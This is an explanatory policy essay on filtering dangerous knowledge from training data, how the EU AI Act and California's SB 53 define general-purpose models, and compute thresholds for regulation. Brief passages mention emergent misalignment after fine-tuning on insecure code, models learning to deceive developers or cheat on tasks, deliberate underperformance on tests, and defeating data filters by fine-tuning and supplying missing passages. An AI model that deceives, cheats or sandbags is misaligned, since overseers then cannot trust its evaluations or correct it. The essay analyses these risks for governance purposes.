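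Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment. Chen and colleagues removed documents about weapons, replaced them with other documents to keep the amount of data the same, and trained a new model. Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would give 25%, the model's lead over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model did not get significantly worse at prose, code, or harmless chemistry and biology. But even without filtering, the model knew little about weapons, so the result is weak evidence about models that know a lot. Chen and colleagues describe the model's size only as "medium" and did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

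### Whether filtering works in larger models

One worry is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, so whatever slips through a filter will be enough for them. Rathi and Radford studied this by filtering medical content from the training data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a model can learn a surprising amount from short fragments. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from French phrases quoted in English documents.

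Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. It was also slightly worse at biology, which is closely related to medicine, but not at other sciences or the humanities.

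This is encouraging, but Xiaomi's largest model has more than 500 times as many parameters as the largest one in these experiments. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, and that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter missed. They also found that small increases in the filter's error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but that makes the model worse at everything.

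Filtering mistakes are expensive to correct. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter has failed, and may have to start again. Filters must also handle many languages and text that is harmful in one context and useful in another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly describes data-filtering experiments as costly, error-prone and slow to give results.

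The loss to legitimate users need not be permanent. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to people it trusts. It could make the complete model by training the filtered one further on the missing material, which is fairly efficient for a company that has the data. This would work better for a company that keeps control of its models than for one that publishes them for anyone to download.

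### Knowledge is easier to remove than behavior

Filtering has worked less well against offensive or harmful behavior. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two studies in which developers removed toxic and other harmful text before training. Even after further safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into such behavior than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts, found in few documents, to help with a biological weapon, whereas it needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a criminal's request, and can learn the elements of such behavior almost anywhere in its training data.

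Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation. After they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the best token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. It could apparently distinguish a subject it had been trained on from one it had not. Recognizing an insult is different because most of its words are familiar.

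Filtering training data only partly reduces the danger from image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that filtering cut the share of unsafe pictures from 28.2% to 18.3% on prompts designed to produce them, with no measurable loss of picture quality. A safer version of the component that interprets the prompt brought the share down to 9.6%.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the same distinction between complex scientific knowledge and simple tendencies such as toxicity. *Open Technical Problems* adds that the effects of filtering seem to last when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a niche topic.

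This weakens the case for filtering as a way to prevent emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers or cheat on its tasks, and Rathi and Radford expect their own results to extend to such material. Filtering might well keep a model from learning particular tricks, but it seems less likely to remove a general willingness to cheat, since a model can also learn that from a badly designed scorer long after pre-training.

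### Working out what the filter removed

A model might also reconstruct a missing fact from the text that remains. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave GPT-3.5 thousands of examples of distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One distance puts the place on a circle around a known city. A second leaves at most two possible points, and a third usually determines which is correct. No single example identified the place, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers from it.

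The place was Paris. Across five such cities, the model named the right one 56% of the time, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. It could also answer questions about the local food. In another test, models learned from individual coin flips, and the researchers could usually tell from a model's answers whether its coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling those coins apart with reasonable confidence takes more than 100 flips. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

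This result suggests that filtering might fail, but it doesn't show that it does. GPT-3.5 had already been trained on text about Paris and only had to match the city to a new name, whereas a model trained on filtered data would have to infer information that its training data never contained. The examples were also much tidier than ordinary training text. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable and thought models of the time were unlikely to use it for anything dangerous, but that assessment is more than two years old, and today's models are far more capable. O'Brien and colleagues left a great deal of ordinary science in their training data, and their filtered models still did not infer enough of the missing biology to beat chance on the harder test. Nobody knows whether a much larger model would.

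### Putting the pieces back together

The easiest way to get around a filter may be to give the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it did well on questions about the biology removed from its training data. An agent that can search the internet could find such passages by itself. Circuit breaking made the model worse at using the passage, and combining it with filtering worked better than either defense alone. But no defense they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

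The researchers point out that anyone who can have an agent search for the information could also search for it themselves. This is somewhat reassuring if the danger lies in a single fact, but less so if the hard part is understanding and applying a technical paper, which a capable general model could do for someone who lacks the training.

People can also misuse several models or tools in combination, even if each is safe by itself. Separating abilities protects the public only while they are hard to recombine, and chat interfaces are making that easier for biological and chemical software. Bengio and colleagues say that there is little research on how much this helps beginners, and that most evaluations examine one tool at a time, although a real project might use several.

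### Why hacking is harder to exclude

Filtering out the training data for one skill can protect against many dangerous combinations of skills, including ones nobody has thought of. In the earlier example, a model with four independent skills, each 90% reliable, completed the whole task about 66% of the time. If filtering reduces one skill to 25%, the model completes the task about 18% of the time, and it also does worse at every other task that needs that skill. The developer still has to guess which skill matters, and the benefit disappears if the model can look up what it is missing.

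Knowledge of dangerous viruses is a good candidate for removal because it appears in documents that a program can recognize, and most customers would not miss it, although some biologists would. Hacking skills are much harder to leave out because, as with Claude Mythos Preview, they can develop from the general abilities that customers pay for. A company could avoid training a model on security exercises like Xiaomi's and remove published attack code from its data. This might slow the model's learning of hacking skills, but it would still learn how programs work and how they fail.

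Filtering out hacking material would also make the model less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks to prevent them. *Open Technical Problems* treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive work. Researchers do not yet know in general which training texts produce which abilities, so a developer could not be sure what to delete to remove hacking skills but keep programming skills.

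## How law can define a general-purpose model

Any law that treats broad models differently from narrow ones must define which models are broad. The EU's AI Act has the most developed definition, which depends on whether a model can do "a wide range of distinct tasks". But the number of tasks depends on how they are divided. A model that translates among ten languages does one task if all translation counts as a single task, and 90 if each pairing of source and target language counts separately.

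### Lists of tasks

*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) examines lists that a regulator could use to count the tasks a model can do. O*NET, an American database of occupations, has one list of 19,500 task statements and another of 300 broader work activities. If the statements were spread evenly, each activity would contain 65 of them. A model that could do everything in one activity would then score 1 on the list of activities and 65 on the list of task statements. The longer list counts recommending economic policies and advising on them as two separate tasks.

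Some task lists suit only certain kinds of model. BIG-bench contains 213 tasks for testing language models, such as identifying legal chess moves. An image generator could do almost none of them, even if it could make many kinds of pictures.

In 2022 Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a policy organization, proposed defining general-purpose systems with an official EU list of tasks. A system would qualify if people could reasonably foresee it doing a broad range of the listed tasks, for example at least ten, without substantial modification. How strict that threshold is would depend on the list, which did not exist. Ten would be demanding on a list of 300 broad activities, but a program that only drafts policy papers might manage ten on a list of 19,500 narrow tasks. Moës offered this as a temporary solution. He preferred a standard EU test of generality with a pass mark, which he did not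 specify.

### Four ways to recognize breadth

Uuk and colleagues compared four tests: the number of tasks a system can do, how well it does them, how easily it adapts to new ones, and whether it develops abilities as it grows. They wanted a test that is easy to apply, works for many kinds of AI and survives changes in technology.

Counting tasks has problems beyond choosing which ones to list. Officials would have to keep adding tasks as new products appeared and removing those that overlapped. A developer could also design or describe its system so that its task count stayed just below the legal threshold.

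Counting tasks also means little without measuring how well the system does them. A crude autocomplete program could in theory write a complex report, but the report would be terrible. Regulators could use existing benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), but they would have to choose suitable ones and set a pass mark for each task. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could make its system look worse than it is.

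A model's adaptability is harder to hide. A language model can often do a new task after reading an instruction or a few examples, whereas a face recognition system works only on pictures. The makers of the game AI Dungeon customized GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found prompts that let them use its other abilities. A company therefore cannot make a broad model narrow just by selling it for one purpose. However, Uuk and colleagues caution that some systems without a fixed purpose cannot adapt in this way. A regulator would also have to decide how much retraining a model can need and still count as adaptable, since developers can teach almost any network another task with enough training.

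Defining general-purpose models by emergence most directly addresses the worry about unplanned abilities. If a system gains new abilities as its size, data or training compute grows, nobody can confine it to a fixed set of tasks in advance, but a regulator also cannot reliably identify it before those abilities appear. A system that has shown no emergent abilities may still be general-purpose, and in 2023 most of the evidence for emergence came from language models.

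Uuk and colleagues suggest that a system should count as general-purpose if it passes any one of the four tests, although they think the tests work best together. This would make evasion harder, because a developer's system would have to fail all four. But a single badly chosen threshold could then include narrow systems by mistake, and Uuk and colleagues leave all the thresholds for the EU to set.

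### From the Council's draft to Article 3(63)

The EU tried several definitions while it was drafting the AI Act. The Slovenian presidency's 2021 draft exempted the developers of general-purpose systems, but the Council reversed this under the French presidency in May 2022. Boine and Rolnick (2023) recount in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that developers would then have had to meet most of the requirements for high-risk AI if their systems might have high-risk uses. Developers could have avoided this by excluding such uses in the instructions, and Boine and Rolnick expected many to do so.

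The Council's final draft, in late 2022, covered any system "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions". Its examples included recognizing speech, detecting patterns and translating, so a program that only recognized speech could have counted as general-purpose. Uuk and colleagues thought the draft might even cover linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. In a survey they cite, 45% of EU start-ups said their systems met the draft definition, and another 13% were not sure.

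OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the Council had settled its text, but the European Parliament still had time to respond and adopted two definitions in June 2023. A general-purpose system was one that people could use in or adapt to a wide range of applications it was not specifically designed for. A foundation model was one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Only the second definition required the designer to have aimed for breadth.

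The final Act moved away from defining general-purpose models by intentions. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and be able to do many different tasks competently. It must also be possible to build the model into a variety of other systems. The article mentions, but does not require, training on large amounts of data with self-supervision, in which the answers come from the data, as when a model predicts the next word.

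Article 3(63) deals with unplanned abilities better than the Council's draft, under which a developer could have argued that it never intended its model to do so many things. The definition in Article 3(63) depends on the breadth of the model's abilities, whether or not the developer intended it.

The article excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could therefore argue that a model it has only tested is not yet covered, even if the model causes harm during the tests. However, "placing on the market" can include some internal use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the example of a model used in internal processes essential for providing a product or service to others.

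### The Commission's compute test

Article 3(63) does not specify how many tasks make a wide range, but the recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, offer some help. Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, should count as general. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model.

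In July 2025 the Commission turned this into a simpler test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject the idea of a precise list of tasks as unworkable. Instead, a model is presumptively within the definition, subject to exceptions, if it meets two conditions:

- its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP
- it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text

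Text includes computer code. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

For many language models, developers can estimate training compute with the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used in training. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose compute because it combines the size of a model with the amount of training data, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily. It acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure of generality.

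The guidelines' own examples show some of the test's imperfection. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. A model with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, used about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above it. The smaller model counts as general-purpose under the test because its training used more computation, but that does not show that it can do more tasks.

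DeepMind's Gato was trained on 604 tasks, but with 1.2 billion parameters it would have needed about 14 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, far more than DeepMind used. Gato would therefore fail a test meant to identify breadth, unless the Commission made an exception.

The Commission originally proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a model that met the original conditions would have been presumed general-purpose unless its developer showed otherwise. In the final version, the conditions are only "an indicative criterion". The Commission raised the threshold because the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic and other non-commercial researchers, whom it did not consider representative of the developers the Act should cover. The new threshold of 10²³ FLOP still covers many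 models. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be.

### Exceptions in both directions

A model that passes the compute test is not general-purpose unless it has significant generality and can competently do a wide range of tasks. A model with both qualities can be general-purpose even if it fails the test. The Commission expects such cases to be exceptional.

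Most of the Commission's examples are models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, that do only one kind of job. Models that transcribe speech, read text aloud or compose songs meet both the compute and output conditions, but the Commission would exclude them because they perform a narrow range of tasks. It would also exclude a sound effects generator that can produce speech but cannot keep a short conversation consistent. Models that play chess or predict the weather don't meet the output condition.

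The examples in the guidelines are not entirely consistent. The guidelines treat models that sharpen or repair images as meeting the output condition, although that condition mentions only images made from text. They also treat making pictures from text as a wide range of tasks because the pictures can be so varied, but treat making songs from text as a narrow set. Songs can be varied too, so a regulator could count either activity as one task or as thousands.

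The exceptions therefore require a judgment about generality, which the compute test was supposed to avoid. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge points out in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that "significant generality" remains undefined. This probably matters little for a chatbot or a chess program. It matters more for a model built for one profession that retains many abilities from its earlier training, such as a legal assistant that can also write software.

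The test also leaves out some dangerous models by design. A model that designs proteins normally produces neither ordinary language nor pictures, so it would probably fail the output condition however much compute its developer used. That makes sense if the aim is to identify broad models, but a government would need other rules for dangerous narrow ones.

The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission began using its new powers on August 24, 2026, when the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information.

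There is no known change in 2026 to the definition or the compute test. In April, the Commission's FAQ still gave the 10²³ figure and called the test "not an absolute rule". The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes these amendments and mentions no change to the definition in Article 3(63). The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary, and may later use benchmarks to judge generality.

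### Measuring generality directly

A study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, explored how such a benchmark could work. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid counting tasks by measuring the mental abilities that many tasks require. The study gives their advice, not the Commission's position.

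They started with 14 abilities, drawn partly from theories of human intelligence, and chose four that they considered most relevant:

- attention and search, or finding the relevant information
- comprehension and expression
- forming concepts, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They left out physical movement, for example, because a model can do much intellectual work without it. They accept that other choices would be defensible.

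They measured the four abilities with ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues' set of questions rated by how much of each ability they demand. A model's ability is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. To test logical reasoning at level 3, for example, evaluators use questions that demand level 3 reasoning but discard any that demand more than level 3 of another ability, because a model might fail those for lack of the other ability. If the model answers 70% of the remaining questions correctly at level 3 and 30% at level 4, its ability is about 3.5.

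The evaluators then average the four domain scores and compare the result with a threshold. The type of average can change the result. A model that scores 5 in three domains and 2 in the fourth has an ordinary average of 4.25. Its geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, is about 3.98. Its harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily, is about 3.64. With a threshold of 4, the model would count as general-purpose only under the ordinary average. But the 15 language models in the study usually scored so evenly across domains that the choice of average made little difference.

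The threshold made a much larger difference. These are the eight models with the highest ordinary averages; the other seven scored 2.85 or less.

| Model | Average | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14 billion | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
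| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | 3.68 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 3.63 | Yes | No | No |

A threshold of 3.5 admits eight of the 15 models, 4.0 admits four, and 4.5 admits one. At 4.0, a model with 14 billion parameters passes and a Llama model with 405 billion fails. The smaller model was distilled from a larger reasoning model, which probably helped it on questions that required reasoning. But it would be strange to call the smaller model general-purpose and not the Llama model, which can also chat, translate, summarize and write code.

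Burden and colleagues do not recommend a fixed threshold, but they write that 4.0 seems to match what experts and users intuitively regard as general-purpose. They name GPT-4o as an example of a model that passes, although its score in their table is 3.90. If the table is correct, 4.0 is too high to match that intuition.

The average measures how good a model is as well as how broad it is, so a model that is equally weak at everything would score low despite its breadth. The Act requires competence, so some minimum makes sense. But because the best models keep improving, more models would pass a fixed threshold over time, which is reasonable if they have become competent at many tasks. Burden and colleagues suggest revising the threshold as models improve. If regulators kept raising it, though, a model could stop being general-purpose without losing any abilities, just because newer models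 were better.

Burden and colleagues also considered requiring a model to pass in at least three of the four domains. This would tolerate one weak area, but small changes to the rule could reclassify several models at once. They would also like to tie the scale to human performance, so that level 3 would mean a question that about one person in 1,000 can answer. Level 5 would mean one person in 100,000, which would take too many volunteers to confirm directly, so they suggest estimating the hardest levels from results on easier ones.

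Compute has two practical advantages over direct testing. A developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. A false compute figure is also harder to get away with than a deliberately low test score, if the regulator can check the records. Burden and colleagues want controlled testing to stop developers from making models underperform on purpose. Regulators would also have to decide which tools a model may use during the test, because a calculator or web search can greatly improve its results. Direct testing would be most useful for models near the compute threshold and for developers who claim an exception.

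### California and other jurisdictions

California's SB 53 combines a description with a compute threshold. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks, which is almost the same wording as the European Parliament's 2023 text. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, 1,000 times the EU's figure for an ordinary general-purpose model.

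California therefore avoids most arguments about whether a small model is broad enough, because small models are far below its threshold. In principle, the description still matters for large models, since a developer that used more than 10²⁶ operations on a weather-forecasting model could argue that it had not designed the model for generality. The reference to design also makes California's wording less suited than the EU's to a model that becomes broad by accident, although the developers of today's largest language models clearly want them to be broad.

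Most governments have not tried to define breadth this closely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and proposals in the EU and 19 countries and territories, excluding the United States and China, where most leading developers are based. Seventeen of the 20 had at least one definition of general-purpose AI or a related class, such as generative AI, but only 42 of the 101 relevant documents contained one.

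Those 42 documents contained 52 definitions, just over two-thirds of which did not mention the ability to do a variety of tasks. Many instead defined generative AI by what it produces, such as text or images. Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan had only definitions of this kind. These definitions are easier to apply because nobody has to count tasks, but they put a program that only draws cartoons in the same category as a chatbot that can also write software. They could also miss a broad model that controls robots, because it produces movements rather than text or pictures.

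Only the EU and South Korea added a capability threshold and a power for officials to designate particular models. Elsewhere, a developer has to decide whether its model fits a written description. Only five of the 20 binding instruments defined a general-purpose model, compared with nearly half of the guidance, strategies and other non-binding documents, even though a definition would have had more legal effect in a binding instrument. The other 15 binding instruments may not need one, since a rule against AI-generated sexual images, for instance, can work without it.

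The comparison probably favors the EU, because Schwab and colleagues based its criteria partly on the EU Act, as they acknowledge. They scored definitions on six features, including scale, variety of tasks and use as a foundation for other systems, and only the EU's definition covered all six. They also chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole.

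Rules for developers do not entirely avoid the problem either. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger counts research on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a company could dispute which spending qualifies. But the dispute would matter less, because a company that spends far more than $1 billion on such research would be covered wherever the boundary lay.

How precise a definition needs to be depends on its legal consequences. In the EU, the basic duties for a general-purpose model are to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, so misclassifying a borderline model is usually tolerable. Misclassification would be much more serious under Aguirre's liability rules, which would let a developer return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is narrow. A direct limit on multi-task training would be even harder to write, because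 regulators would have to determine how many tasks a model was learning, not just whether it could do many. Neither the EU's definition nor California's provides a way to count them.

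## Compute thresholds and the question of what counts as one model

The EU and California impose their heavier duties above a threshold of training compute, mainly because developers can estimate compute early and would struggle to hide the chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud contracts that a big run requires. The European Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep checking during training. A developer that expects to cross the threshold must report its estimate to two significant digits and explain its method.

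### What the thresholds count

The usual estimate, 6 × parameters × training tokens, comes from counting operations. For each token, the network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

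6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but less than half of California's 10²⁶ threshold for frontier models. Above 10²⁵, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and protect it from attackers.

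The two laws count slightly different kinds of computation. The EU's total covers computation meant to make the model more capable before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material written by a model (Recital 111 of the Act). California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, but does not mention synthetic data. Neither total includes the computation customers use to run the finished model.

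Neither total measures how many tasks a developer combined. A company could replace some recipes in its training data with an equal amount of hacking exercises without changing either total.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Capability tends to rise with training compute, which regulators can measure early and cheaply and outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler would not use compute to decide which precautions a developer must take, because that decision should depend on better evidence, such as tests of the model.

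A compute threshold can include a harmless model, and the EU has a remedy for this mistake. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue, using test results or forecasts, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The developer has to prove its case and must comply with the duties while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

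A compute threshold can also miss a dangerous model. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) expects this to happen often. She points to small models that outperform much larger, older ones because their developers used better data and methods. Developers can also improve a finished model with tools or step-by-step reasoning, using little or no additional training compute. She would prefer thresholds that are updated as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

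Later developments have strengthened her case. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model it had released earlier that year. OpenAI had concentrated on the training that follows pre-training. A threshold between the two totals would have covered only the weaker model. A model's capabilities also depend on how much compute is used to run it. In AISI's simulated network attack, Claude Mythos Preview got further when it could process more text, although its training compute was the same.

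Heim and Koessler's argument still holds, because a compute threshold can work as a filter without ranking models correctly, as long as every dangerous model is well above it. But that becomes harder to ensure as developers learn to get the same ability from less training compute.

### Whether the EU has moved its threshold

The Commission has not changed the 10²⁵ figure. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows it in the text of the Act as amended to July 27, 2026, and no later change is known. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, which it can do without a full legislative process.

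Member states have pressed the Commission to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that as of April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months.

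It is not obvious whether a compute threshold should be raised or lowered over time. As companies train larger models, a fixed threshold covers more of them, including some well behind the leaders. Raising it could exclude those models, but more efficient training also makes the models below the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Changing the threshold can fix one of these problems only by making the other worse.

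### When a modified model counts as a new one

A regulator has to know what counts as one model before it can add up the compute behind it. The European Commission defines this differently for the original developer than for everyone else.

The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, and it counts all the original developer's later work on the model, before or after release, as part of the same model. It chose this broad view because merging, distillation and similar techniques make it hard to separate one model from the next. If a new round of reinforcement learning by the developer taught a released model to hack, it would still count as the same model. But the developer would gain little from this if the model had systemic risk, because it would have to keep assessing and reducing the risks throughout the model's life.

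Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, that would be

(3.8 × 10²⁵) / 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 6 × 405 billion operations per token, the company would need to train the model on about 5.2 trillion more tokens, a third of the original 15.6 trillion. Ordinary further training leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so that number cancels out and the rule compares amounts of data. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat modifiers of small and large models equally.

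A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, that is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For Llama 3.1, the substitute would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold based on its actual compute, so a company that knows less about the original model could face a stricter test.

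The European Commission set the threshold high so that most fine-tuning would not bring new duties. When the AI Office consulted on a draft in 2025, it assumed that nobody had yet modified a model heavily enough to take on the systemic-risk duties, according to Out-Law News. Anyone whose changes exceed the threshold normally has to document only those changes and the data used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission and manage the new model's risks.

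Much smaller changes can matter, however. About 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated subjects. If each example contained 500 tokens, the set would total 3 million tokens, and the one-third rule for Llama 3.1 requires about 1.7 million times as many. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission will assess significant changes case by case, so it could still decide that a small modification had created a new model. But a company deciding for itself whether it has new duties would probably rely on the one-third threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger avoids this question for the companies it covers.

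### Judging a modification by its effects

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring how much a model's behavior has changed. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, but it does not represent the Commission's position. Evaluators would test the model before and after the change on the same four abilities that Burden and colleagues use to measure generality. They would then add up the differences, ignoring whether each was a gain or a loss:

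d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

The o values are the original model's scores and the a values are the altered model's. If the scores were 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 before the alteration and 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.8 after it, the distance d would be 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.0. The altered model counts as new if d is above a threshold, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave to policymakers to choose.

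They prefer this sum to other measures of distance partly because successive changes in the same direction add up. If three companies in turn each raised the same ability by 0.4, the final model would be 1.2 away from the original, even though each company might have used far less than a third of the original compute.

Evaluators could also compare the two models' answers to individual questions. Two models can have the same overall score but get different questions right. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a measure called CAPA, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

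CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The simplest version of CAPA compares only the models' final answers. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is about 0.71, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. This method can detect narrower changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions the evaluators choose. Pacchiardi and colleagues favor the ability scores because general-purpose models are meant to do many kinds of tasks.

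Because this distance compares only abilities, it can miss changes in a model's tendencies. A model fine-tuned on insecure code might begin to lie but keep all its abilities, and its distance from the original would then be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest measuring tendencies as well, but leave the method for future work. For now, neither the one-third rule nor the ability scores would reliably detect emergent misalignment.

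Pacchiardi and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that compute is a reliable proxy for changes in a model's behavior. They say researchers would need experiments to learn how well compute, cost or the amount of data predicts such changes, and that the answer will differ between training methods. Removing a skill is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects.

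### Merged models, distilled models and agents

The two tests can give different answers when someone other than the original developer makes the change.

| Change | One-third rule | Change in abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Merging two existing models | Probably not new, if only the merging calculation counts | Depends on which parent is the comparison |
| Distilling a large model into an existing small one | Usually not new | Could be new |
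| Adding tools without further training | Not new | Not new, even if the whole system can do more |

Merging models takes very little computation. But the one-third rule compares the computation used for a modification with that used to train a single original model, and a merged model has at least two parents. If the second parent's training counted as part of the modification, the total could easily exceed a third of the computation used to train the first.

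The behavioral test has a similar problem. The model that combined Japanese with maths was probably much better at quantitative reasoning than its Japanese parent, but it may have differed much less from its maths parents on questions in English. A regulator would have to decide whether a merged model must differ from all its parents or only one to count as new.

If a company distills several of its own specialist models into one, and all of them come from the same pre-training run, the Commission's approach treats the result as the same model. If the company starts with another developer's small model, the one-third rule applies. Suppose that model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A teacher model with 200 billion parameters then generates 50 billion tokens of worked answers. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2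 × 10²² FLOP, and training the student on the answers takes another 3 × 10²¹. The total is about 4% of the original compute, well below one-third. The student could still have become much better at reasoning, in which case Pacchiardi and colleagues' test would show a large change.

The rules on AI systems usually cover an agent with added tools. The AI Act Service Desk says an agent is typically a system that contains a general-purpose model, so the rules on general-purpose models can apply too. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise treat tools, better prompts and software that organizes several copies of a model as additions outside the model. A chatbot that gains access to a computer terminal may therefore become much more dangerous without becoming a new model. Fine-tuning a model to use a tool, however, does alter the model.

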